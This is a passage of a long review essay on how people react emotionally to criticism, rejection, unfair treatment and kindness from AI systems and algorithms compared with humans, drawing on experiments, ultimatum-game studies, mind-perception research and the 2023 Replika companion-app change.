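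Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by whom people blamed. People were more willing to blame themselves for a bad result when an AI had assessed their calculations or a human had assessed their judgement. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that criticism from an AI lowers self-efficacy, because accepting fault for a failure can make a person both want to improve and doubt that they can.

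However, the two sets of results conflict over creative work. Thinking up ideas for a coffee area is a judgement task, so people would be expected to take the manager's criticism more to heart, but Li and colleagues found that the AI's criticism reduced people's confidence more. One possible reason is that Manager Wang personally recommended ways to improve, which may have implied that he thought the employee could do better. The AI gave almost the same advice in an impersonal form ("It is recommended"), which people may have found less encouraging.

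### A manager who passes on an AI's words

Employees may also receive AI-written criticism from a human manager. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026), 192 Hungarian employees imagined getting feedback from their supervisor. They all read the same text, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. Each was told either that the supervisor had written it, that the supervisor had written it and AI had polished it, that AI had drafted it and the supervisor had reviewed it, or that AI had written it and the supervisor had sent it unchanged.

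The unchanged AI text made people feel worse than the supervisor's own words (3.86 against 4.76 on a scale from 1, "very bad", to 7, "very good"). They were also less motivated, less willing to correct their mistakes and much less inclined to ask the supervisor for help (3.43 against 5.31). They expected the AI text to damage the relationship and the supervisor's own feedback to improve it slightly.

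People may have been reacting to the supervisor, so this result doesn't necessarily show that criticism hurts more from an AI. A supervisor who forwards an AI's text unchanged seems not to have bothered to think about the employee. When the supervisor wrote the feedback and used AI only to polish it, people's reactions did not differ significantly from their reactions to fully human feedback.

Thuillard and colleagues distinguish between the source of feedback, which produces the evaluation, and the medium, which delivers it. In Marót and colleagues' study, the source was an AI and the medium was a human, so the human could cause offence by using the AI. An AI system that the company uses openly for everyone would not send the same signal. The feedback text was also partly positive, so the results don't isolate the effect of criticism.

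The source made no significant difference to how much people expected to keep thinking about the feedback through the day. The averages were 3.64 for the supervisor's own words and 3.45 for the unchanged AI text. This is one of the few results about effects beyond the first few minutes, but people were only predicting how they would react.

### Judging work that nobody did

Much of this evidence comes from imagined situations. In Li and colleagues' first two experiments, Wang and colleagues' first experiment, Marót and colleagues' study and the story of Chen Yu, 1,085 people responded to evaluations of work they had never done. This is a particular problem for identifying which emotion people feel, because they can predict the wrong one, as the women in Woodzicka and LaFrance's study did.

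The evidence for extra anger at an AI is the most vulnerable to this problem, because participants in the only experiment that found it answered questions about a fictional person's feelings. They may have drawn on a common belief that people resent being judged by algorithms. The finding on shame is better supported, because when Li and colleagues' participants had done a real task, the gap in shame was 0.39 standard deviations, within the range found in the two experiments with imagined jobs.

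Even then, Manager Wang was not the participants' boss, and the verdict had no effect on their careers. Criticism should threaten a person's standing more when it comes from someone they work with, so these experiments may understate how much more shame a manager's criticism causes than an AI's. They may also understate anger at an AI, because no participant lost a bonus or a promotion over its verdict.

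## Rejection and unfair treatment decided by algorithms

A bank that answers a loan application with the single line "We are unable to approve your request" can hurt the applicant without insulting or criticising them. The applicant doesn't get the loan and also learns that the bank judged them a bad risk. The loan is lost whether a person or an algorithm decided, so any difference between the two should lie mainly in how the judgement feels.

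### Credit for a yes, blame for a no

Companies often hesitate to let algorithms reject customers because they worry about their reaction. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies in which people learned that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected them. People were less pleased with an acceptance when an algorithm had made the decision. When they were rejected, it made less difference who had decided. Managers had predicted a different pattern.

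In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, people applied to a country club and were all accepted. A person named Sam reviewed some applications, a robot reviewed others, and an algorithm shown as a cartoon man or woman, also named Sam, reviewed the rest. People felt best about the club when the human Sam had accepted them and worst when the robot had. They felt about as good when the cartoon Sam had accepted them as when the human had, so a name and a drawn face made up for most of the human's absence. Because no one was rejected, the study can't show whether a face also makes an algorithm's rejection more hurtful.

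Yalcin and colleagues explain their results by how people account for good and bad outcomes. Customers like to think they earned an acceptance, and they find this easier when a person made the decision. When an algorithm accepts them, they feel like one number among many. When they are rejected, they protect their self-worth by blaming the decider, which is about as easy with an algorithm as with a human. They might tell themselves that the employee was prejudiced or that the algorithm could not understand their situation.

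However, these studies mainly measured what people thought of the company, not how hurt they were. Customers may rate a bank badly but feel fine if they blame it for the decision, or feel worthless and still rate it well if they blame themselves. A smaller gap between reactions to humans and algorithms also doesn't show that people react equally to both, although Knowledge at Wharton describes customers as equally unhappy with bad news from either.

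Customers who were not told whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision assumed it was a human, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked. This matters for job applicants because some employers use AI to reject candidates automatically. If rejection by an algorithm does hurt less, only applicants who know that an algorithm rejected them benefit.

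### After a cancelled project

Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser, in *Less human, less positive?*, measured feelings directly. They asked 153 German workers to imagine that they had spent a year getting a product ready for the market. Their manager then decided either to launch it or to drop it because it did not meet customers' requirements. The manager was a human, an AI system, or a human and an AI deciding together. Afterwards, people filled in the PANAS mood questionnaire. The table shows their average positive feelings, from 1 to 5:

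| Who decided | Product launched | Product dropped | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 3.93 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Human and AI together | 3.64 | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| AI | 3.00 | 2.37 | 0.63 |

The difference in how positive people felt after good and bad news was 0.35 times as large with an AI manager as with a human one. This ratio doesn't measure only how much bad news hurt, because good news, like inclusion in the virtual-reality experiments, is not a neutral baseline. Most of the gap between AI and human managers comes from the good news, which left people 0.93 points less positive when an AI delivered it. After bad news, people with an AI manager felt 0.22 points more positive than those with a human one, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.16 to 0.60, includes zero.

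(Lochner and colleagues count this result as support for their prediction that good news would shrink the AI's disadvantage. The averages show the opposite.)

Negative feelings, which are closer to hurt, did not differ significantly between decisions made by a human and by an AI. The data are too limited to support Lochner and colleagues' conclusion that AI leadership is not emotionally harmful. With about 25 people per group, a difference between two groups would have to be at least 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The interaction between the decision and who made it also narrowly missed significance (*p* = .051). People reported slightly less negative feeling when the bad news came from an AI, so the result leans, if anything, towards a relative effect below 1.

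The scenario was also a mild rejection. The manager dropped a product, and an employee can be disappointed by that without feeling judged.

### When a refusal seems fair

People may take a refusal better if they think the process was fair. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) compared AI and human decisions in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students imagined being interns in a dispute over who deserved a job offer and the credit for a project. Either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22). Among students who won, fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the AI and the manager.

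The pattern was similar when employees imagined missing a bonus, and when they imagined losing their job after causing a car accident. In another experiment, the bad news was real but trivial. Students played a game of clicking on dots, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their practice round. All of them had to play five more rounds, and they thought this was fairer when the AI had decided it.

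One reason seems to be that people think of AI as unemotional and so less likely to be biased. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of people's views on AI in hiring and performance reviews. Among respondents who saw racial bias in hiring and reviews as a problem, 54% expected AI to make things fairer and 13% expected it to make them worse. But when Choi and Chao reminded people that AI can be biased, the difference in perceived fairness shrank. An applicant who suspects discrimination may not trust the software at all. In early 2023, a job candidate sued a cloud company, claiming that its hiring software discriminated against black and older applicants.

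A fairer refusal doesn't necessarily hurt less, because it gives people less reason to be angry but more reason to doubt themselves, as employees in Li and colleagues' study did after an AI criticized them. Choi and Chao measured perceived fairness and whether people accepted the decision or stayed committed, so their results don't show whether people felt better or just stopped objecting.

Their results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that customers find it as easy to blame an algorithm as a human. This may be because Choi and Chao told participants in the dispute that the AI would consider similar cases, company policy and their past behaviour, which gave them little reason to complain that it had ignored their circumstances. A customer who is refused without an explanation can imagine any flaw in the decision.

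### Splitting ten dollars

Economists and psychologists study reactions to unfair treatment with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept an offer of $2, but people reject offers of this size about half the time, giving up $2 to make the proposer lose $8.

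Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, tested whether it matters who makes the offer. Nineteen people met ten supposed partners and then lay in a brain scanner, where they played one game with each partner and ten games with a computer. The two sets of offers were identical. Everyone accepted the even splits. They rejected the worst offers much more often when these came from a human (the computer figures follow from the reported test statistics):

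| Offer out of $10 | Rejected from a human | Rejected from a computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 | 61% | 34% |

The anterior insula, a brain area that responds to pain and disgust, was also more active after unfair offers from humans than after the same offers from the computer. People whose insula responded more strongly rejected more offers. Sanfey concludes that unfairness from a human provokes a stronger emotional reaction. But the anterior insula also responds to hunger and thirst, so its activity doesn't prove that anyone was angry.

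In *I'm Worth More than That*, Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) asked 44 participants about their anger and had them respond to 20 offers to split £10, half supposedly from earlier volunteers and half from a computer. Participants rejected 60% of the unfair human offers and 50% of the unfair computer offers, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06). They often rejected the computer's unfair offers too, although *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* describes the usual pattern of rejections as occurring only when people think they are playing a human.

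The gap in anger was clearer. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their anger at 33.2 after unfair human offers, 21.5 after unfair computer offers, and about 2.5 after fair offers from either source. The relative effect is (21.5 − 2.5) / (33.2 − 2.5), or about 0.62. With the human effect treated as fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.83, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate is close to the 0.56 for anger in Ludlage's experiment with the rude chatbot.

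Some participants may have reported the difference in anger they thought they ought to feel, because everyone played against both sources and gave their ratings after the game, when they could compare the two.

With that caveat, about 12 points of the anger seem to depend on intention, because a human who offers £2 has chosen to keep most of the money. The other 19 points appear even when no person made the offer. People may be disappointed to get £2 when an even split would have given them £5, or annoyed with whoever set up the computer to be so stingy.

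### Accepting an offer without forgiving it

The rejection rates don't show whether people mind unfair treatment by a computer. A responder who was equally angry at the human and the computer might still reject only the human's offer, because punishing the computer would cost $2 and achieve nothing.

Researchers can test this idea with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, people rejected unfair offers less often in this game than in the ultimatum game. In both games, their anterior insula was more active when they received and rejected unfair offers, so the unfairness probably still bothered them when they couldn't punish it.

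Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, also found that people rejected the fewest offers when rejection cost the proposer nothing. They recorded brain activity and facial expressions as signs of anger, and concluded that people's preferences about how to share money explain rejection better than their emotions do. Dunn and colleagues' data are consistent with this conclusion, since people who reported more anger at unfair offers were hardly more likely to reject them (a correlation of 0.09).

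Rejection rates are therefore a poor measure of hurt, and the anger ratings are better evidence that unfairness from a computer upsets people less. People also do not always treat punishing a machine as pointless. In Jauch and colleagues' studies of exclusion, participants punished computers about as much as humans.

### Outrage on someone else's behalf

Amazon developed a hiring algorithm that marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the algorithm amid public outrage and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based an experiment on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a personnel specialist or an algorithm rated them lower than men.

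In the main test, with 770 people, outrage averaged 61.1 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. There were reasons to expect the opposite, since an algorithm can affect thousands of applicants and people tend to judge unusual practices more harshly. But participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. Adding participants after checking the results can produce false positives, but they found the same effect in five further studies, including one with 1,503 people in the UK.

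Algorithms also got less praise. A company's reputation improved less when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. Similarly, customers in Yalcin and colleagues' study were less pleased with a favorable decision when an algorithm made it than when a person did.

The result depends on people seeing less prejudice in algorithms than in humans, and they don't always. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster on four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. By Bigman and colleagues' explanation, people should then be more outraged at the algorithm.

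Moreover, the participants in the outrage experiments judged how badly a company had treated women they didn't know, and lost nothing themselves. A woman rejected by the algorithm loses the chance of a job, even if the algorithm has no sexist motive. Until an audit reveals the bias, she may also believe that her low rating accurately reflects her abilities, which could hurt more than knowing that a sexist person had read her application.

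Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and they warn that weaker outrage may make people less willing to act together against discrimination. An applicant whom an algorithm treats unfairly may therefore get less help from others, even if the rejection hurts as much as one from a person.

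## How belief in a mind behind the words changes the hurt

Bigman and colleagues found that people are less outraged at a biased hiring algorithm than at a biased manager because they see less prejudice in the algorithm. Targets of hostility may reason similarly. After the first sting, they can ask who did this, why, and what it implies about them. Someone whom a chatbot calls boring may decide that a program can't find anyone boring, or may wonder whether it noticed something their friends are too polite to mention.

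### What people think goes on inside a machine

Mind perception is the judgement that something can feel, which psychologists call "experience", or can plan and act, which they call "agency". Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes the survey behind this distinction, in which 2,399 people compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. Experience includes fear, pain, rage and pride, while agency includes self-control, planning and thought. Feeling contempt takes experience, and choosing words that will hurt somebody takes agency.

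*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) measured perceived agency and experience for 14 AI systems and 12 other things, on scales from 0 to 100. Adult humans scored about 94 for agency and 97 for experience. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency but only between 5 and 17 for experience, where a robotic puppy scored highest among them. ChatGPT's score for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's. These ratings suggest that people would see a little planning behind a chatbot's insult but almost no contempt.

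However, participants rated a photograph and a short description, and they might rate a chatbot differently just after it had insulted them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) points out that the same person may see a mind in an AI in one situation but not in another.

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise. People know most about humans, so they use that knowledge to interpret other things, especially things that look or sound human. They also want to understand and predict what is around them, and assuming that a machine has intentions is one way to do so. Finally, people want company, so lonely people should see more human qualities in a pet or a machine.

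A hostile chatbot could trigger all of this. It uses fluent language, and some people talk to it because they are lonely. Because most chatbots are polite, its rudeness also needs explaining, and "it dislikes me" is an easy explanation. An insult could therefore make a chatbot seem more human, which would make the insult hurt more. This is a guess, though it is consistent with the theory.

### Harm that someone intends

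In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008), 43 people thought a partner in the next room was choosing tasks for them. One task was to rate the discomfort of an electric shock to the wrist. For some participants, the partner chose the shock. For the others, the partner chose a harmless listening task, but a computer swapped the choices without the partner knowing, so they got the shock anyway. These participants knew about the swap.

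People rated the discomfort of deliberate shocks at 3.62 out of 7 and that of equally strong accidental shocks at 3.00. If 1 means no discomfort, the accidental shocks hurt about three quarters as much as the deliberate ones (2.00 / 2.62 = 0.76). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.05 to 1.2 points, so intent may have added very little discomfort or a great deal.

The accidental shocks also hurt less and less with repetition, while the deliberate ones did not. If insults work the same way, people might get used to a rude chatbot but not to a rude colleague, so the relative effect would fall over time. A four-minute chat like the one in Ludlage's experiment is too short to show this. But insults may work differently, and both of Gray and Wegner's groups had a human partner. Participants also saw the partner's choice before each shock, so knowing the intent may have changed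 their first reaction as well as their later thoughts.

Hidalgo (2021) proposes a rule that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Under this rule, a machine's insult lacks malice, but good intentions can't excuse its clumsy remarks, as they might when a friend says "you look tired." Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* likewise argues that people judge computers more severely when things go wrong.

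People may be less upset by a machine's mistake than by a person's, even if they blame the machine more severely. *Why human mistakes hurt more* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) found that its 250 participants reacted with stronger negative emotions to errors by a human than to errors by an AI, whether the errors were minor or serious.

The gap between how much people minded the human's errors and the AI's was smaller among those who thought AI had more capacity to feel. Perceived agency made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people take offence at a mind that can feel, rather than one that can merely plan. But the gap could shrink because people minded the AI's errors more or because they minded the human's less, and only the former would mean that seeing feelings in an AI makes it more upsetting. The researchers also measured these beliefs rather than changing them, so other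 differences between people who see feelings in AI and those who don't could explain the result. And because errors aren't aimed at anyone, the findings may not apply to insults.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment in which researchers led some participants to see more of a mind in an AI. Those participants held the AI more morally responsible, by 0.35 standard deviations, and the company less responsible, by 0.34. These differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have given *p*-values between .08 and .09. Seeing more of a mind had no significant effect on how harmful people thought the outcome was or how disgusted they felt. The experiment is therefore slight evidence that belief in a mind changes whom people blame, but it doesn't show that the belief makes the harm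 feel worse.

People can also attribute malice to an AI system's creators. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, participants were more outraged by a biased hiring algorithm when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it. A chatbot's insult may likewise hurt more if the user thinks somebody at the company wanted the chatbot to be cruel. Some people attribute the bad motive to the algorithm itself, as in Surdel and colleagues' studies.

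### Kind words with an AI label

An insult is sincere if the speaker feels the contempt it expresses. The best experiments on whether people care about a machine's sincerity use kind words rather than insults. Kind intentions can even affect how food tastes. According to Medical Xpress (2012), people enjoyed a candy more, and found it sweeter, when it came with a note hoping it would make them happy than when the note said the giver had picked it at random and didn't care.

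*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and got a sympathetic reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. These people found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. They rated the reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

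Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care* reports that labeling a reply as AI made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed an understanding of the person's feelings, but made people value it less when it mainly claimed to share those feelings or to care. Many people chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. Some chose to wait just to have a human read their story, even though they would get no reply.

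The basic result seems solid. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with 272 people and a different language model, and found a somewhat larger effect (0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original). People rated the empathy of replies lower when they were labelled as AI, but still gave them about 8.5 out of 10.

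Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found less evidence of a discount. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for someone facing a breakup. Humans had written half of the texts and an AI the other half, and participants saw them labelled as human, as AI or not at all. The label had no significant effect at the strict threshold the researchers had set (*p* < .01), but both the human and the AI texts scored lower on all four ratings when labelled as AI than when labelled as human, by 0.04 to 0.22 points out of 5. These eight differences are not independent, because the same people gave all four ratings, but a small discount seems more likely than none.

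The two teams may disagree because Rubin and colleagues' participants received sympathy for their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for someone else. People probably care more about sincerity when the words are addressed to them. If so, experiments in which people read insults aimed at strangers will underestimate how much the source matters.

In a study by Kleinert et al., students and a partner spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's answers were prepared in advance and were the same whether the researchers called the partner a human or an AI. The students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles. Closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label.

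Closeness grew by 1.21 points during the conversation with a "human" and by 1.03 with an "AI", or 85% as much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in growth, about −0.09 to 0.45, includes zero. More than half of the final gap seems to have existed when the main conversation began, after the partners had exchanged only details such as their names and subjects of study. So the label may have lowered people's expectations more than it changed their response to what the partner said. People also wrote less to the "AI" (182 words versus 198), and those who wrote more tended to feel closer, so people may have felt less close to the "AI" partly because they made less effort.

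In one experiment in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 294 people describe a bad encounter to a chatbot, which they believed was either an AI or a hotline worker. They thought the support was more effective when they believed it came from an AI. One reason may be that they had expected little empathy from an AI, since it exceeded their expectations by more than the supposed human did. The researchers had not preregistered this study.

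| Study | What people rated | Human label | AI label | Advantage of human label (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to their own story | 9.15 | 8.46 | 0.47 |
| Kleinert et al. | Closeness to a partner | 4.17 | 3.72 | 0.24 |
| Festor and colleagues | Quality of AI-written advice for someone else | 4.13 | 3.91 | 0.23 |
| Raveendhran and Foulk | Effectiveness of support | 2.59 | 3.00 | −0.33 |

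### Knowledge, standing and gossip

An insult is easy to dismiss when it comes from someone who knows nothing about you. A chatbot has no information about a user at the start of a first conversation, but after an hour of confidences it may have more than most of the user's colleagues do. People also find AI writing perceptive. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, AI-written advice scored 4.08 out of 5 for recognising the other person's feelings, compared with 3.56 for human-written advice, and whether the advice was labelled as AI or human made no significant difference. If a chatbot that has seemed perceptive tells a user "you push people away", the user may take it as an informed opinion. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested only kind advice.

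People can also reject a judgement because the judge has no right to make it. A colleague who is always late has little standing to complain about lateness, as does a chatbot that has never had to get to work on time. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* that people followed an AI supervisor's ethical recommendations less than a human's, apparently because they worried less about how the AI would judge them. This reduced worry should also make a moral reproach from an AI hurt somewhat less.

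In Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot study, 199 people rated how capable they expected humans and AI to be of judging people negatively. Humans scored 6.20 out of 7 and AI 3.76. The AI score was much lower but still close to the middle of the scale, so people didn't rule out that an AI could disapprove of them.

Having the moral standing to judge someone's character is different from being competent to judge their work. PsyPost describes an experiment in which teachers rated an AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, but deferred more to its harsh grades than to identical grades from a human. They apparently took the harshness as a sign of rigour. A chatbot that calls someone selfish may therefore be easier to ignore than one that calls their essay incoherent.

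A human who thinks badly of someone can also tell others, which a chatbot in a private chat usually can't do, although an employer's system may pass its assessment to a manager. Another of Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments indirectly tests whether this difference matters. They had 1,099 people imagine working in a bookshop and listen to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. Participants then described the incident to a coworker, a stranger at a support hotline or an AI, and all heard the same comforting reply.

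Fear of being judged by the listener averaged 3.21 out of 5 with the coworker, 3.12 with the hotline stranger and 2.80 with the AI. The difference between the coworker and the stranger was not significant, even though only the coworker could gossip at work. People seem to have minded that a human was listening, regardless of whom that human could tell. But the coworker was imaginary, so there was no risk of real gossip, which may worry people more.

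When 448 people described real incidents and got live replies, they again feared judgement less from the AI than from a human (1.39 against 1.74), but their mood, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly. The human and AI replies varied in quality, which may have hidden a small benefit.

### Why cruelty may not get the same discount

People value kindness a little less when it comes from a machine, and they discount mainly the parts that require feeling. "I care about you" means little from something that can't care, but "you sound worn out because you are doing two people's jobs" is just as perceptive from a machine. Hostility can be divided in the same way. "I can't stand you" depends on a feeling, while "people avoid you because you only talk about yourself" may be true whoever says it. By this reasoning, a machine's dislike should hurt much less than a human's, but its criticism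 should hurt nearly as much as a human's.

An AI's sympathy can impress people because they expect so little of it. They also expect less negative judgement from an AI than from a person, so its contempt could come as more of a shock. The point about contempt is conjecture, because Raveendhran and Foulk tested only support.

Some of the evidence on decisions and criticism suggests that people's reactions weaken less when a machine treats them badly than when it treats them well. In Yalcin and colleagues' studies, the source made less difference to how people reacted to a rejection than to an acceptance. In Marx and colleagues' experiment, it made less difference to reactions to criticism than to praise on one bodily measure.

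Other results go the opposite way. The relative effects for Ludlage's rude chatbot (0.64) and for anger at a computer's unfair offers in Dunn and colleagues' study (0.62) imply larger reductions than the relative effect for growing closeness in Kleinert et al.'s study (0.85). The experiments differ too much for the ratios to be strictly comparable, but they don't support using the reduction for kindness to calculate the reduction for cruelty.

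### Who is more affected

If seeing a mind behind the words increases the hurt, people who readily anthropomorphise should be hurt more by machines. The results are mixed. In Arlinghaus and colleagues' research on exclusion, people who saw their coworker as more human reacted more strongly. Jauch and colleagues' research on exclusion also supports the prediction. Xu and colleagues found that people more prone to anthropomorphise followed an AI supervisor's moral advice more, as did people who dealt with a more humanlike AI. But Lea found no link between anthropomorphising and how people reacted to rejection by the robot that played Connect 4.

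One possible explanation is that what people think of a particular machine matters more than their general tendency to see human qualities in things. Someone may talk to their car and still see a robot playing Connect 4 as just a machine. However, the hurt can also shape what people believe about a particular machine, because those upset by a robot may start to see it as more human.

The machine's behaviour matters as well. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of people's brain activity when robots made mistakes. When the robots were expressive, two brain regions worked together more closely, which predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin and, in turn, a fall in trust. Expressionless robots did not produce this brain pattern. The study measured trust, so it shows only that a lifelike robot's failures can affect people differently, not that they hurt more.

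According to Epley and colleagues' theory, lonely people should see more of a mind in a chatbot. They may also have fewer friends to reassure them after it insults them. But loneliness could increase the hurt from humans by the same proportion. Suppose a human's insult raises one person's distress by 2 points and a chatbot's raises it by 1.5. If a lonelier person reacts 50% more strongly to both, the increases are 3 and 2.25 points. The chatbot hurts the lonelier person more than the first person, but its effect on each is 75% of the human's.

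The same distinction applies to people who are sensitive to rejection, meaning that they anxiously expect it and react strongly to it. They may be hurt more by a chatbot only because they are hurt more by everyone. Social anxiety could even lower the relative effect. If socially anxious people fear other people's judgement, knowing that no person is judging them might help them more than it helps others. Raveendhran and Foulk's results make this plausible, but they studied employed adults in general rather than socially anxious people.

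Depression might have the opposite effect, though this too is conjecture. A depressed person who already believes they are worthless may accept a chatbot's insult as confirmation, without caring whether the chatbot meant it. Kleinert et al. excluded people with mental health problems, so their finding that the AI label reduces closeness may not apply to the people for whom the question matters most.

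Children might be quicker than adults to assume that a rude machine dislikes them, because they have had less time to learn what machines can't do. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review that covers children's use of voice assistants, explains that people interpret machines using knowledge of themselves and other humans, which young children have before they know much about software. But Chiasson found little evidence that children respond socially to computers, and among Zhou and colleagues' adult participants, the older ones more readily included an excluded AI.

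Attitudes and values had small effects on reactions to kindness. People's attitudes to AI slightly influenced how they rated advice in Festor and colleagues' experiments. In Kleinert et al.'s study, people who cared more about the welfare of others and of nature felt closer to a "human" partner (a correlation of 0.24) but not to an "AI" (0.02). That analysis was exploratory, and its result was only just significant (*p* = .043).

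### Knowing that it feels nothing

Someone who knows that a chatbot feels nothing, including contempt, seems to have no reason to be hurt by its insults. On this view, the hurt is a mistake, like taking offense at a parrot, and should fade once people remember what they are talking to.

People don't need to believe that a machine feels contempt for them to be hurt by what it says. A student who fears that they are stupid can be hurt by the word "stupid" in a list of randomly chosen sentences. The student may be wrong about themselves, but the hurt doesn't depend on a false belief about the machine.

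People can also know one thing and react as if they believed another. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review, describes how dealing with a humanlike machine automatically triggers human social scripts. People say that ChatGPT has about as much feeling as a rock, yet Kleinert et al.'s students grew closer in 15 minutes to a partner they believed was an AI. These were different people and different AIs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

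Psychologists have also compared what people say about a robot's mind with indirect signs of what they assume, such as whether they expect it to act on a false belief. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, most of these signs don't match people's stated opinions, but the signs that people see feelings in the robot do. This weakens the argument that hostility from an AI hurts, because contempt is a feeling. People who say a machine can't despise them may mostly mean it, even if they still treat it as if it has beliefs and plans.

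Knowing that a chatbot is only a program therefore probably protects people from some kinds of hostility better than others. It gives them a good reason to dismiss a chatbot's claim that it hates them, but not its claim that their novel is dull, because a program could be right about that.

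## Rejection and abuse by companion apps

Participants in Ludlage's experiment had known their rude chatbot for only a few minutes, so they had little to lose when it insulted them. Users of companion apps, which offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, may have talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year. If it turns cold, they lose something they valued.

Users of companion apps may be upset by hostile words, by a companion that stops showing affection, or by losing the product. Losing a product isn't hostility, and people can grieve the loss without feeling rejected, as they do when a television series ends. Most studies of these apps measure users' distress without separating these causes.

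### How a chatbot becomes someone whose opinion counts

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health, written between 2017 and 2021 by users of the popular companion app Replika. Many users had turned to Replika because they were lonely or depressed, and many found that it helped. It seemed to listen without judging them, and it seemed to need them. It described its own worries and family history, and told users that it was lonely and missed them when they were away. One user felt guilty about neglecting the chatbot and imagined it waiting by its phone.

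Laestadius and colleagues call this emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that people maintain even when it harms them. It differs from overuse of social media because these users worried about the app's feelings as well as their own. They became attached even though they knew Replika was a program. One user wrote that the chatbot wasn't real, but that the two of them "really" loved each other.

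In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 Replika users to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three and lower than a close family member. But the participants were recruited from Reddit groups for Replika users, and they felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. Replika may have outranked their close friends partly because those friendships were weak.

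Attachment also makes the relative effect depend on which human the companion is compared with. Suppose rejection raises a user's distress by 1 point when it comes from a stranger, 2 points from the companion and 4 points from a spouse. The relative effect is then 2 compared with the stranger and 0.5 compared with the spouse. The spouse is the fairer comparison for a user who treats the companion as a partner.

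### Replika turns cold

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted and exchanged sexual messages with paying users now replied, "let's change the subject". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Some wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

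This was a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for many people at once without a researcher arranging it. De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Software classified the tone of each post:

| Posts per day | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |
| Positive | 24 | 60 |

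Negative posts increased sixfold. Much of that increase came from people posting more, but their share of all posts also rose, from about 25% to 38%. The share did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change itself probably caused the rise.

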